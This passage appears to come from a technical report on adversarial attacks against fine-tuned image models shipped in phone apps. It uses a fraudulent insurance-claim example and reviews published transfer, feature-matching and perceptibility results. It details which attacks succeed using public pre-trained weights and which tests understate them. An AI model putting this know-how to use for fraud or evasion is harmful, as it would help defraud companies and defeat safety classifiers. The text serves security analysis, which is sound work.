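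Phones differ most from servers in the row for the defence. Liu and colleagues justify their unaware attacker by arguing that confidentiality and product packaging make full information hard to get. On a phone, however, the code that filters or cleans a photo usually sits in the same app package as the model, so someone who can extract the weights can normally read the defence too. An attacker with the weights but not the defence is plausible mainly when the defence runs elsewhere, for example as a filter on the insurer's server.

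### Why extra knowledge cannot hurt the attacker

Let K be everything an attacker knows, and let S(K) be the success rate of the best attack that uses only K. If K′ contains all of K and something more, then

S(K′) ≥ S(K),

because the better-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and run the same attack. The two attackers must have the same goal, perturbation budget, queries and computing power. Vacanti and Van Looveren draw the practical conclusion that security against white-box attacks implies security against all weaker ones.

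The inequality concerns the best possible attack, and a tester only ever runs particular ones. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, tested a defence that scrambles the pixels of each image in an order set by a secret key. One attack used only the public pre-trained model. For the other, the attacker knew the defence, guessed a key and fine-tuned a surrogate with it. All the results below are for ℓ∞ changes of at most 4 out of 255:

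| Defended model | Accuracy when the attacker ignores the defence | Accuracy when the attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| All weights fine-tuned, blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Small added matrices trained (LoRA), blocks of 16 by 16 pixels | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The better-informed attack did worse against the fully fine-tuned model, apparently because a surrogate built with the wrong key was less useful to the attacker than the plain public model. But an attacker who knows the defence can still use the public model, so the defence should be credited with at most 78.76%. That figure would be lower if the two attacks succeeded on different images and the attacker could try both.

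The LoRA result shows the opposite danger. A developer who tested only the uninformed attack would have reported 79% accuracy for a model that an informed attacker defeats almost every time.

The inequality does not rank every pair of attackers. A public-weights attacker with one attempt and a black-box attacker with unlimited attempts each have something the other lacks, and which does better depends on the product. The usual ranking of white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers holds only when each attacker has everything the next one has, including the queries.

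### When an attacker has only the public weights

Machado and colleagues expected white-box attacks to be the least frequent in practice, because access controls keep unauthorised people away from a system's components. That is sensible for a server, but a phone's owner already has the components, so a developer needs a more specific reason to assume that attackers will use only the public pre-trained weights.

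One such reason is the effort of extracting models. An attacker who wants to fool many apps occasionally, rather than any particular one, can prepare altered photos on a popular public model and try them on every app without extracting any shipped model. Many attempts will fail, but each takes little effort. The insurer might face such an attacker running a website that promises to "improve" claim photos for any insurer.

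Protected hardware may also limit an attacker to the public pre-trained weights, if the fine-tuned weights never leave a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is less safe when only part of the model runs inside the TEE. Some designs for language models disguise the remaining weights and send them to the phone's ordinary processor. Huang and colleagues describe an attack called ArrowMatch, which compares the directions of the disguised weights with those of the public pre-trained weights to recover the private weights that the threat model assumes are secret.

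The assumption also fits models the attacker has no copy of. A company may fine-tune a public model and run it only on its server, or a phone may adapt the weights to its owner's handwriting or voice. Another person's installation contains neither set of weights, and getting the adapted ones would require access to the victim's phone.

None of these reasons applies to the insurer's plain LiteRT file, which is the same on every phone. The argument against assuming that attackers have only the public weights is that one person can recover such a file and share it with everyone else, including the claimants, most of whom could not recover it themselves.

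How hard it would be for an average customer to extract the weights is a poor guide to how many customers can use the resulting attack. Suppose that recovering the weights and building the attack costs €10,000, and that an insurer pays €400 more for a dent than for a scratch. Someone who makes one claim would lose €9,600, but a fraud ring would break even after 25 claims, and anyone given the finished tool for free would profit from the first claim.

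### Designing for everything but the key

In cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, a rule that MaungMaung and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The rule makes sense because designs leak and are hard to replace, while a good key is short, random and easy to change.

The fine-tuned weights make a bad key, partly because the insurer gives them to every customer. They also start from public values, so an attacker begins with a good guess. A nearly correct model can be good enough to produce adversarial examples that transfer, whereas a nearly correct key to a well-designed cipher is useless. Meng and Chen took their random choice of autoencoders from cryptography. Carlini and Wagner defeated it without finding the defender's weights, because autoencoders trained in a similar way were close enough.

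MaungMaung and colleagues propose a real key that differs on each device, so that breaking one phone's model should not break the others. This helps when the attacker and the victim have different phones. It helps the insurer much less, because the claimant attacks the model on their own phone and needs only that phone's key, if it is readable there.

The objection to Kerckhoffs's principle is that a company also has to decide where to spend money, and it cannot work out how much it stands to lose just from knowing that its model is insecure against a white-box attacker. In 2020, both Machado and colleagues and Vacanti and Van Looveren regarded an effective defence against white-box attacks as an unsolved problem, so a company that insists on one may have no model to ship. It can reasonably ask how much a weaker attacker would have to spend, and whether a given measure raises that amount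 enough.

If encryption raised the cost of extraction in the example from €10,000 to €40,000, a ring would need 100 claims to break even, which would give the insurer's fraud team more chances to notice. Retraining the model each month might force the ring to start again, but only if photos made for the old weights fail on the new ones. They may still work, because two models fine-tuned from the same parent may well share weaknesses.

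The threat model can include both views. It should first state what happens under a white-box attack, including the largest loss the payment rules allow, and then estimate how difficult the attack is for weaker attackers. The insurer must not present the second result as if it were the first. "A public-weights attacker with ten attempts succeeds on 5% of photos" would be a useful statement about difficulty, but it would not apply to a garage that has the shipped weights.

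### Where the attacker can reach the system

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access, so NIST's taxonomy covers knowledge and capabilities in different sections. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues classify attackers of mobile models by the point at which they reach the system.

An input-level adversary controls what goes into the model but does not change the model or the phone's software. This attacker may know only the task, such as what kind of photo the app expects and what its labels mean, or may also know the weights. The claimant with an edited photo is an input-level adversary in either case.

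A model-level adversary can access the model file to copy or change it. Examples include the rival insurer who wants the model and someone who changes the weights so that ordinary photos produce the wrong label. A recent attack called TYPHON makes such changes without using gradients. The insurer's check for a genuine, unmodified app addresses changes to the weights but not copying.

An execution-level adversary watches or interferes with the model while it runs. What this attacker learns varies a great deal, so the term "execution-level" alone doesn't specify what the attacker knows. Reading a phone's memory can reveal the complete weights, whereas Liu and Wang, as described by Huang and colleagues, inferred only the model's architecture from a device's power consumption.

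An attack can involve different kinds of access at different stages. A dishonest garage that reads decrypted weights from its own phone's memory has execution-level access there, but it needs only input-level access to submit the altered photo from an ordinary phone. The threat model for that claim should specify "input-level access, white-box knowledge". A reviewer who read only "input-level" might assume the attacker was a customer guessing at edits, while one who read only "white-box" might spend the budget on protecting the model file from changes, even though this garage never changes it.

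## Measuring how far public pre-trained weights help an attacker

Published success rates for attackers who have only the public pre-trained weights range from below 1% to 100%. The rate for a particular product depends mainly on how much fine-tuning changed the pre-trained model's features and on how the attacker uses the pre-trained model.

### Imitating the features of another photo

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, describe an attack that exploits the copied layers directly. Suppose the insurer's attacker has a photo x of a scratched door and a photo xₜ of a dented one. Write T_K(x) for the features that layer K of the public parent computes for a photo x. The attacker alters the scratch photo until its features resemble those of the dent photo. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered photo x' that

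minimises ‖T_K(x') − T_K(xₜ)‖, with dist(x', x) < P,

where P is the perturbation budget.

If the developer froze the first K layers, the shipped model computes the same features at layer K as the parent does. The later layers receive only those features, so if the features of x' and xₜ match exactly, both photos get identical scores, whatever the later layers' weights are. The attacker doesn't need to know those weights or to try the photo on the shipped model first.

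A small budget rarely allows a perfect match, so the attack depends on getting close enough. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the parent model and which layers the developer froze, but has neither the fine-tuned weights nor the training photos. For an untargeted attack, this attacker compares five photos with different labels and imitates whichever is easiest to match. Computing each altered photo took about two minutes on one graphics card, which would not deter a fraud ring.

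Wang and colleagues measured the budget in DSSIM, which compares the structure of two images and ranges from 0, for identical images, to 1. They preferred it to the ℓ2 distance because attacks limited by ℓ2 often left tattoo-like patterns on faces. They chose budgets small enough that they themselves could not see the changes.

| Task | Parent, and what the developer retrained | Budget (DSSIM) | Success, chosen wrong label | Success, any wrong label |
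|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face, output layer only | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | VGG16, output layer only | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16, last 6 of 16 layers | 0.005 or 0.01 (the paper gives both) | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | ResNet50, all layers | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Each rate comes from 1,000 attempts on photos that the model had classified correctly. The targeted rate falls from over 90% to about 1% as the developer retrains more layers. But the tasks also differ in parents, budgets and number of labels, so the table does not isolate the effect of retraining.

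Better evidence comes from tests in which the attacker imitated features at different layers of the same model. On the traffic-sign model, attacks succeeded most often at layer 10, the last frozen layer. They succeeded less often at later layers because the parent's features no longer matched the shipped model's, and at earlier layers because those compute lines and edges, which are hard to imitate with small changes. On the face model, attacks on layer 13 or later succeeded more than 88.4% of the time, but the success rate dropped to 1.2% at layer 10 and earlier.

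The iris model is an exception. Untargeted attacks on it succeeded almost every time, whichever layer the attacker imitated, because the model was very sensitive to noise of any kind. The 100% success rate against it is therefore weak evidence that the public weights help an attacker.

### When retraining every layer changes little

Retraining the whole model does not always stop the attack, despite the flower result. Wang and colleagues also followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to build a model that distinguishes ants from bees. At a budget of 0.001, the targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with only the output layer retrained and 87.4% with every layer retrained. They attribute the similar rates to short training at a low learning rate, which changed the weights only slightly.

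The ants-and-bees test was easier for the attacker than the flower test because any error in a two-label model produces the label the attacker wanted. That does not explain why retraining every layer made almost no difference. The number of layers a developer unfreezes is evidently a poor measure of how well fine-tuning protects a model.

Many developers cannot retrain a model thoroughly. When Wang and colleagues cut the face model's training data from 90 photos per person to 50, its accuracy was 97.69% if they retrained only the output layer, but 19.1% if they retrained two more layers. Google's cloud tutorial in 2018 also froze every layer except the output layer by default, and the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on a flower classifier built that way.

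### How much drift the attack can withstand

The useful quantity is the drift, meaning how far fine-tuning moved the features. If the shipped model has a linear output layer, as most classifiers do, a short calculation gives an amount of drift up to which the attack is certain to work.

Write S(x) for the features that the shipped model passes to its output layer, and T(x) for the parent's features at the same layer. The output layer gives each label i the score wᵢ · S(x) + bᵢ. The calculation uses four numbers:

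- r is the mismatch that remains after the attack, the distance between T(x') and T(xₜ).
- d is the largest drift for either photo, so that ‖S(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ d for both x' and xₜ.
- m is the target label's margin on the target photo, meaning its score in the shipped model minus the next-highest score.
- L is the largest weight difference ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ between the target label t and any other label j.

The route from S(x') to S(xₜ) can go through T(x') and T(xₜ). Its three stages have lengths of at most d, r and d, so the direct distance satisfies

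‖S(x') − S(xₜ)‖ ≤ r + 2d.

The target label's lead over label j is (wₜ − wⱼ) · S + (bₜ − bⱼ). If the features move by a distance of at most r + 2d, this lead changes by at most L(r + 2d). It was at least m on the target photo, so on the altered photo it is at least m − L(r + 2d). The attack must therefore succeed if

L(r + 2d) < m.

Take a dent photo with m = 4, an output layer with L = 2, and an altered scratch photo with r = 0.8. If the drift is at most 0.5, then

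2 × (0.8 + 2 × 0.5) = 3.6,

which is less than 4, so the model is certain to answer "dent". If the drift can reach 0.7, then

2 × (0.8 + 2 × 0.7) = 4.4,

and the guarantee is gone. The changeover comes at d = 0.6.

The attack may still work at 0.7. The lead shrinks by the full 4.4 only if fine-tuning moved the two photos' features in opposite directions, exactly along the line that separates "dent" from its nearest rival. If fine-tuning moved both sets of features by the same amount in the same direction, the drift cancels out and the mismatch in the shipped model stays at 0.8. The lead then falls by at most 1.6, so the label is still "dent". The inequality can therefore be used to prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is safe.

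An attacker cannot check the inequality without the shipped model, but the insurer has both models and can measure all four numbers. It should measure the drift on altered photos as well as ordinary ones. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared features in pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of a vision transformer, another type of image network. At the layer it examined, the two versions' features were more alike for adversarial examples than for clean images. Measuring drift only on ordinary claim photos could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

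The calculation does not apply to other kinds of output layer. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* reports that a classifier can stop one attack through a public parent model if it considers the overall pattern of the features as well as their weighted sum. Developers can also increase the drift on purpose, as in Wang and colleagues' defence.

### Identifying the parent

An attacker who has the model file can find its parent by comparing it with public models. In their 2021 study of Android apps, Huang and colleagues wrote each model as a list of layers, with each layer's name, output shape and data type. They then compared the lists with those of models on TensorFlow Hub. Their structural similarity is

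2 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (total layers in both models),

where the common subsequence contains the layers that appear in both lists in the same order.

Parametric similarity is the length of the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights in both models, divided by the number of layers compared. For the earlier MobileNetV2 model with a frozen base, it is 154/156, or 98.7%. A high value shows that the developer froze most of the network.

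Huang and Chen kept the parametric measure but based the structural one on edit distance, the number of layers that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other:

(total layers in both models − edit distance) / (total layers in both models).

Both studies use 80% as the threshold for a match, but their formulas make those thresholds different. For two 100-layer models, the first formula reaches 80% when 80 layers match in order. The second can reach it when only 60 match and the other 40 have been replaced, because (200 − 40)/200 is also 80%. A reviewer therefore needs to know which formula was used to interpret a claim that a shipped model is "80% similar" to a public one.

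Parametric similarity counts a layer as different even if fine-tuning changed only one weight in the last decimal place, so it does not measure drift either. The fully retrained ants-and-bees model would presumably score close to zero, although an attacker with its parent model could fool it 87.4% of the time.

These comparisons require the shipped weights, and an attacker who has those can usually attack the model directly. An attacker without them can identify the parent by querying the model. For each candidate parent, Wang and colleagues prepared images that drive its final features towards zero. If the fine-tuned model has that parent and a frozen base, only the constants bᵢ remain in its scores, which are unusually even.

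Wang and colleagues measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. Across seven models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the correct parent and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The method did not work on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose developers had retrained more than the output layer. A failed identification also helps the attacker, since it suggests that the model will be harder to fool and that another target might be better.

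### Parent-only attacks on app models

Huang and colleagues used the pre-trained parent models they identified to attack models from ten Android apps, all fine-tuned from MobileNetV1 or MobileNetV2. They tried 11 attack methods on 10 images per app, and counted an attack as successful only if two researchers could not tell that the image had been altered. Attacks computed on the correct parent succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for attacks computed on a randomly chosen pre-trained model. They call attacks computed on the correct parent "targeted" because of that choice of parent, although any wrong label counted as a success.

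They also found a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its parent and the success of the attacks. That supports the argument about drift, but the correlation rests on ten models, and two of them influence it heavily. Those two were more than 96% similar to their parent, and the attacks on them succeeded 45% and 57% of the time, compared with 4% to 28% for the other eight. Attacks from a random model also succeeded most often on the same two, at 20% and 31%, so part of their weakness was unrelated to the parent.

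In 2022, Huang and Chen compared the parent-only attack with one that used a surrogate adapted to the task. They built three flower classifiers by retraining only the output layer, then attacked each one on 50 photos of bougainvillea, with a budget of 20 on the attack method's own scale.

| Parent | Attack from the parent alone | Surrogate adapted to the task | Adapted surrogate trained against the most easily confused label |
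|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| InceptionV3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |

The difference between 4% and 12% is only four of the 50 photos. Huang and Chen tested the MobileNetV2 setup several times, and the parent-only rate varied between 14% and 22%. The advantage of the adapted surrogate is more convincing because it also appeared with other datasets. On traffic signs, for example, the parent-only attack succeeded 34% of the time and the adapted one 72%.

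However, the adapted attack used more than the public weights. Huang and Chen extracted the shipped model, compared it with public ones to learn which layers the developer had frozen, and read the app's list of labels. They then trained a two-label surrogate from the parent, using only photos that the extracted model had classified correctly. An attacker without the file could train a surrogate on similar photos and guess the frozen layers and the labels, but these experiments do not show how well that would work.

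The same caution applies to their result for real apps. They attacked 53 apps that contain fine-tuned models and succeeded on 38 (71.7%), again using the extracted models. Some of the 15 other attacks failed because the list of labels was missing, and others because the researchers could not find enough training photos for rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer. An attacker with better data might fool those 15 models just as easily.

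Retraining more layers did not help against this better-informed attacker. When Huang and Chen unfroze between 10 and 60 layers of the flower model, the adapted attack succeeded 50 to 58% of the time, compared with 36% when the base was frozen. In a skin-cancer app whose developer had retrained the entire base, the same attack changed the label of 47 out of 50 melanoma photos. Fine-tuning can protect a model against an attacker who has only the parent, but it protects much less against one who can reproduce the fine-tuning.

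### Why 14% is not an upper limit

Huang and Chen's flower classifiers and Wang and colleagues' face model all had frozen bases. Attacks that used only the public parent model succeeded at most 22% of the time on the flower classifiers but 92.6% of the time on the face model, even though the face-model attack also had to produce a chosen label. The difference in success comes largely from how the attackers used the parent.

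Huang and Chen's parent-only attack aims to make the parent misclassify a photo by pushing it across a boundary between two of the parent's thousand labels, such as two breeds of dog. The fine-tuned model has a new output layer with different boundaries, so it may still classify the photo correctly. Wang and colleagues tried this approach on all four of their tasks, and fewer than 0.3% of the altered photos fooled the fine-tuned models. Imitating features avoids this problem because it doesn't use the parent's labels.

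The strength of the perturbation probably matters too. Wang and colleagues used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that fools the parent. The resulting photo only just crosses the parent's decision boundary, so there is little reason for it to cross a new model's boundary as well. Huang and Chen found the same pattern, with a parent-only success rate of 4% for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 16% for the fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole perturbation budget.

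A supplier who reports that "attacks on the public model rarely transfer" may therefore have tested only the weaker approach. If the model has frozen layers, a low transfer rate is weak evidence that it resists attack unless the tester also tried feature-matching attacks.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the task

The attacker in the insurance example knows what the app does and can photograph a dent. Other attacks damage the parent model's features without any information about the labels or the fine-tuning data.

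*Headless Horseman* tested a "label-blind" attack on a classifier with a frozen base. The attack pushes a photo's features towards another of the parent's labels, even though the photo may show nothing that the parent was trained to recognise. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value (ℓ∞), the error rate on CIFAR-10 photos rose from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so noise accounts for about half of the increase. Few of the other studies report this comparison, which is needed to tell how much the parent's weights contributed.

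*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* covers many more models, with 352 classifiers trained from 21 families of public feature extractors, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. Its attack alters a photo so that the features point in a different direction from the original's. This was more effective than a strong black-box attack that used queries, and often came close to a white-box attack. Black-box attacks can need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries for each image, so having the parent's weights also lets the attacker avoid sending many conspicuous queries.

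*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, compares an attacker who knew everything about how the developer trained the model but had no weights with one who had only the parent model's weights. Their attacks were about equally effective, so keeping the training recipe secret is unlikely to help much if the parent is public.

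The study counts an attack as successful whenever the altered photo receives a wrong label, even if the model would have mislabeled the original. An attack that does nothing would therefore score 20% on a classifier with 80% accuracy. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only photos that the model had classified correctly.

#### Segment Anything

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied a more demanding case. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a public model from Meta that outlines objects in an image. Developers have adapted it to outline shadows, camouflaged animals and organs in CT scans. In the versions that Xia and colleagues attacked, developers had adjusted the image encoder, which computes features, by training small added components, and had fully retrained the part that draws the outlines.

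Xia and colleagues identify a second obstacle for the attacker besides drift. Fine-tuning changes the gradient as well as the features, so an attacker who follows the parent's gradient moves in a somewhat wrong direction. In a two-layer network, write A₁ and A₂ for the matrices of derivatives of the parent's layers, and B₁ and B₂ for the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. The attacker's gradient contains the product A₂A₁, whereas the gradient for the fine-tuned model contains

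(A₂ + B₂)(A₁ + B₁) = A₂A₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁ + B₂B₁.

The last three terms are the attacker's error. A network with n layers has 2ⁿ − 1 such terms, so small changes in many layers can add up to a large error. This doesn't establish how large the error is, since the terms may be tiny or partly cancel.

Xia and colleagues add random noise to the parent's gradients while computing the perturbation, to make the attack less dependent on the exact gradient. They also start from a general-purpose perturbation prepared in advance on 20,000 everyday images. The medical model's Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 100. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and ten steps, the attack reduced this score from 81.88 to 5.22, compared with 25.7 for the best earlier attack.

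The gradient noise contributed most of this improvement. Adding it alone to a standard attack lowered the Dice score from 40.83 to 6.34, while adding only the prepared perturbation lowered it to 37.54. On camouflaged animals, whose photos resemble SAM's own training data, the new attack was hardly better than the earlier ones. The structural similarity score was 0.360 under the new attack, 0.366 under the best earlier attack and 0.883 without an attack. This fits the argument, because a task close to the original should require smaller changes to the encoder and leave the parent's gradient more accurate.

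These results show that an attacker can ruin the output of a fine-tuned model without knowing its task, but not that the attacker can choose the output, for example by making the model outline a tumour where there is none.

#### A chosen label without knowing the labels

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, published in May 2026, addresses that limitation for classifiers. The attacker picks a "threat image" and trains a network to produce, for any other photo, a perturbation that gives it the threat image's features. The fine-tuned model should then assign both photos the same label, whatever set of labels it uses. The objective is the same as Wang and colleagues', but the trained network can perturb new photos without a separate search for each one.

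The researchers tested ten public-style encoders on three datasets with ten labels each. Average targeted success rates ranged from 60.83% to almost 100%. The average was lowest when the attacker trained on CIFAR-10 photos and attacked a model that classified animals. In that case, rates for individual encoders ranged from 21.20% to 98.25%. When the attacker's photos came from the same dataset as the model's, the average was at least 94%.

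The researchers froze the encoder in these tests. When they fine-tuned it together with the classifier, average success for six encoders was still between 84.26% and 100%. They explain that the encoder's weights changed very little, so the result resembles the ants-and-bees model more than the flower model. The attack also worked on CLIP, a much larger public model trained on images and text, with average success between 89.08% and 99.73%.

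Two details make the rates hard to apply to a product. The paper gives no number for its perturbation limit, so readers can't compare it with the limits used in other attacks. With ten labels, about a tenth of the photos already belong to the target label and count as successes even without an attack.

Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that an attacker who doesn't know the task can only cause random errors. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuned models, makes that assumption in its threat model. Fine-tuned language models also inherit weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a public language model transfer to its fine-tuned versions better than attacks developed on unrelated models.

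### Choosing a rate for a product

Differences in fine-tuning and in the use of the parent explain much of the range from below 1% to 100%, but the details of the attack can matter just as much. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* compared three measures of the distance between features, using the same encoders and photos. For two of the encoders on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with the ℓ2 distance and never with a measure based only on the angle between the feature vectors. A tester who used only the angle-based measure would have concluded that those encoders were completely robust.

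Budgets are also difficult to compare, even within one study. Wang and colleagues allowed a DSSIM of 0.003 for both faces and flowers, but this corresponded to an ℓ2 distance of 8.17 for faces and 13.52 for flowers. For traffic signs, a larger DSSIM of 0.01 corresponded to a smaller ℓ2 distance of 7.77. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 or 10 colour steps differs from both measures because it limits the largest change to any single pixel value.

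The insurer should therefore rely on the study closest to its own case rather than average the published rates. If it froze everything except the output layer, the face and iris results are the closest, and it should assume that a public-weights attacker will usually get the label "dent". If it retrained all the layers, the published rates for a chosen label range from 1.1% for Wang and colleagues' flower model to 100% for one of the fine-tuned encoders in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. The insurer would have to measure the drift on its own photos to find out which of these two results is more relevant.

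Wang and colleagues paired photos at random, so the attack often had to give a male actor the features of an actress photographed in different light. They note that an attacker could do better by choosing two similar photos. A dishonest garage trying to fool the insurer could do this by photographing a scratched door, denting it, and photographing it again from the same spot. The features of the two photos would probably be close to begin with, so the perturbation would have to change them much less.

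## Deciding when an altered input counts as inconspicuous

A dishonest garage with two well-matched photos still has to decide how far it can change one of them before somebody objects. In the running example, nobody would object, because the server pays scratch and dent claims without human review. The garage could submit a photo covered in coloured speckle as long as the model classified it as "dent".

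An altered input is inconspicuous if the people and automatic checks that actually see it do not notice the alteration. The limit on the attacker therefore depends on who those people and checks are. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they can submit, from changes that nobody can tell from the original to any input at all. Their categories can be adapted to a model on a phone:

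| Who or what sees the input | What the attacker has to submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anything that gets the wrong label | A claim that the server pays automatically |
| An automatic detector | Anything that passes the detector's checks, however odd it looks | A filter on the insurer's server |
| An auditor who samples cases | Something that looks like an ordinary input | An assessor who reviews 2% of paid claims |
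| A moderator or viewer interested in the content | Something that still shows the same content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| A victim who knows the original | Something the victim cannot tell from the original | A photo of the victim's own skin, altered before a skin-cancer app reads it |

An auditor at the insurer would not have the original file, so a slightly brighter or blurrier photo would attract little attention. However, the auditor would see the label "dent" next to a photo of a scratch, and even an invisible perturbation can't hide that mismatch. Subtle changes would help the garage deny fraud, because the mismatch would look like an ordinary model error, but they would not stop the insurer from correcting the claim.

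### Measuring a change on four pixels

Researchers usually set a numerical limit, or budget, on the change to an input instead of asking people whether they notice it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists the largest change to any value (ℓ∞), the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) and the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) as common measures. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to about 3% of its range.

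Adding 8 to every pixel in a two-by-two grey patch, where each pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255, gives a largest change of 8 and a Euclidean distance of √(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = 16. Adding 8 to two diagonally opposite pixels and subtracting 8 from the other two gives the same two values but creates a checkerboard.

Structural similarity (SSIM) distinguishes the two changes because it compares average brightness and pattern separately. For an original patch x and an altered patch y,

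SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)],

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2,

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The constants, usually C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5 on this scale, prevent division by zero. For the checkerboard, the means are equal, so the first factor is 1. The original has no variance, the altered patch has a variance of 64, and the covariance is 0. SSIM is therefore 58.5 / (64 + 58.5) = 0.478, and DSSIM is 0.261.

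| Original | Altered | Largest change | Euclidean distance | DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 / 100, 100 | 108, 108 / 108, 108 | 8 | 16 | 0.0015 |
| 100, 100 / 100, 100 | 108, 92 / 92, 108 | 8 | 16 | 0.261 |
| 60, 140 / 140, 60 | 68, 132 / 132, 68 | 8 | 16 | 0.012 |
| 60, 140 / 140, 60 | 140, 60 / 60, 140 | 80 | 160 | 0.982 |

A viewer would probably not notice that a car door is slightly lighter all over, but might well notice a checkerboard across its smooth paint. The third row shows the checkerboard change on a patch that already has a strong pattern, where DSSIM is less than a twentieth of its value on the flat patch. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that people notice perturbations more easily on flat areas than on textured ones. It uses a "just noticeable difference" map, which estimates the smallest visible change at each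 pixel from the brightness and contrast around it. On a claim photo, such a map would allow larger changes to a gravel drive than to the car's paint.

DSSIM can also be badly wrong. In the last row, the pattern has moved sideways by one pixel. A viewer would hardly notice this in a full-size photo, yet all the measures give very large values. Conversely, DSSIM can be small for a noticeable change, because the value for a whole photo is an average over many small windows. A budget of 0.003, which Wang and colleagues used when matching the features of faces, would allow the 0.261 checkerboard on about 1% of an otherwise unchanged photo.

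### What people notice

Three recent studies tested people at the popular budget of 8/255 and got very different results. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether individual bird photos had been altered. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but recognised most altered photos at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) asked participants to judge pairs of face photos by choosing one of three answers. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, about the rate expected from guessing, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. If participants who saw no difference guessed evenly among the three answers, only about 41% of the answers at 8/255 came from people who saw the change. In a small study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks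 via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), people spotted 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

The images, the attacks and the instructions all differed. Participants in the bird study first saw an example altered at 8/255, so they knew what to look for. The shape of the change matters too. *IAP* (2025) compared two methods that alter only a small patch of an image. Its 28 participants, who had a background in machine learning, identified the altered image 4.2% of the time with one method and 94.5% with the other.

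These differences would matter to the insurer. Suppose that a fraud ring submits 100 altered photos and an assessor reviews a random 2% of claims. If the assessor recognises 80% of the altered photos under review, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%.

At a recognition rate of 27%, the chance is about 42%. An assessor who has a queue of claims and no warning about adversarial examples may well do worse than either group of participants.

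A budget can also be so large that the true label changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some successful attacks within 8/255 changed what people saw in the image, so the model's answer was no longer plainly wrong. CIFAR-100 images are tiny, so this may be rarer with full-size claim photos.

### Do attackers need small changes?

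Gilmer and colleagues object that research on small perturbations mostly addresses a constraint that real attackers don't face. In 2018 they looked for a product whose attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling case. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A subtler attack may be easier to deny or go undiscovered for longer. But if a small change fails, the attacker can usually try a larger one or start from another image.

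*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) responds with the example of perceptual ad-blockers, which recognise adverts by their appearance. An ad-blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and study its classifier as a white-box attacker. The advertising network has to get a particular advert past the ad-blocker and can't keep generating new ones until one succeeds. It also doesn't want users to notice anything unusual. In the tests, changes between 2/255 and 4/255 let publishers and ad networks evade the neural-network classifiers 95 to 100% of the time.

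The reply shows that small changes can be a sensible model of a real attacker. It does not quite establish that the attacker needs small changes, since the user never sees the original advert and can't compare it with the altered one. Tramèr and colleagues describe a small perturbation as sufficient for imperceptibility, and one of their other attacks shows that it is not necessary. That attack targeted an older detection method that compares images by their average brightness pattern. The method withstood small pixel changes, but adding at most three blank rows or columns defeated it every time.

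The insurer's situation is closer to the one Gilmer and colleagues describe. A claimant can photograph the same scratch fifty times in different light and submit whichever photo works. Nobody will compare it with an original. A supplier's test at 4/255 would not cover that attacker.

### Sounds that people miss and software catches

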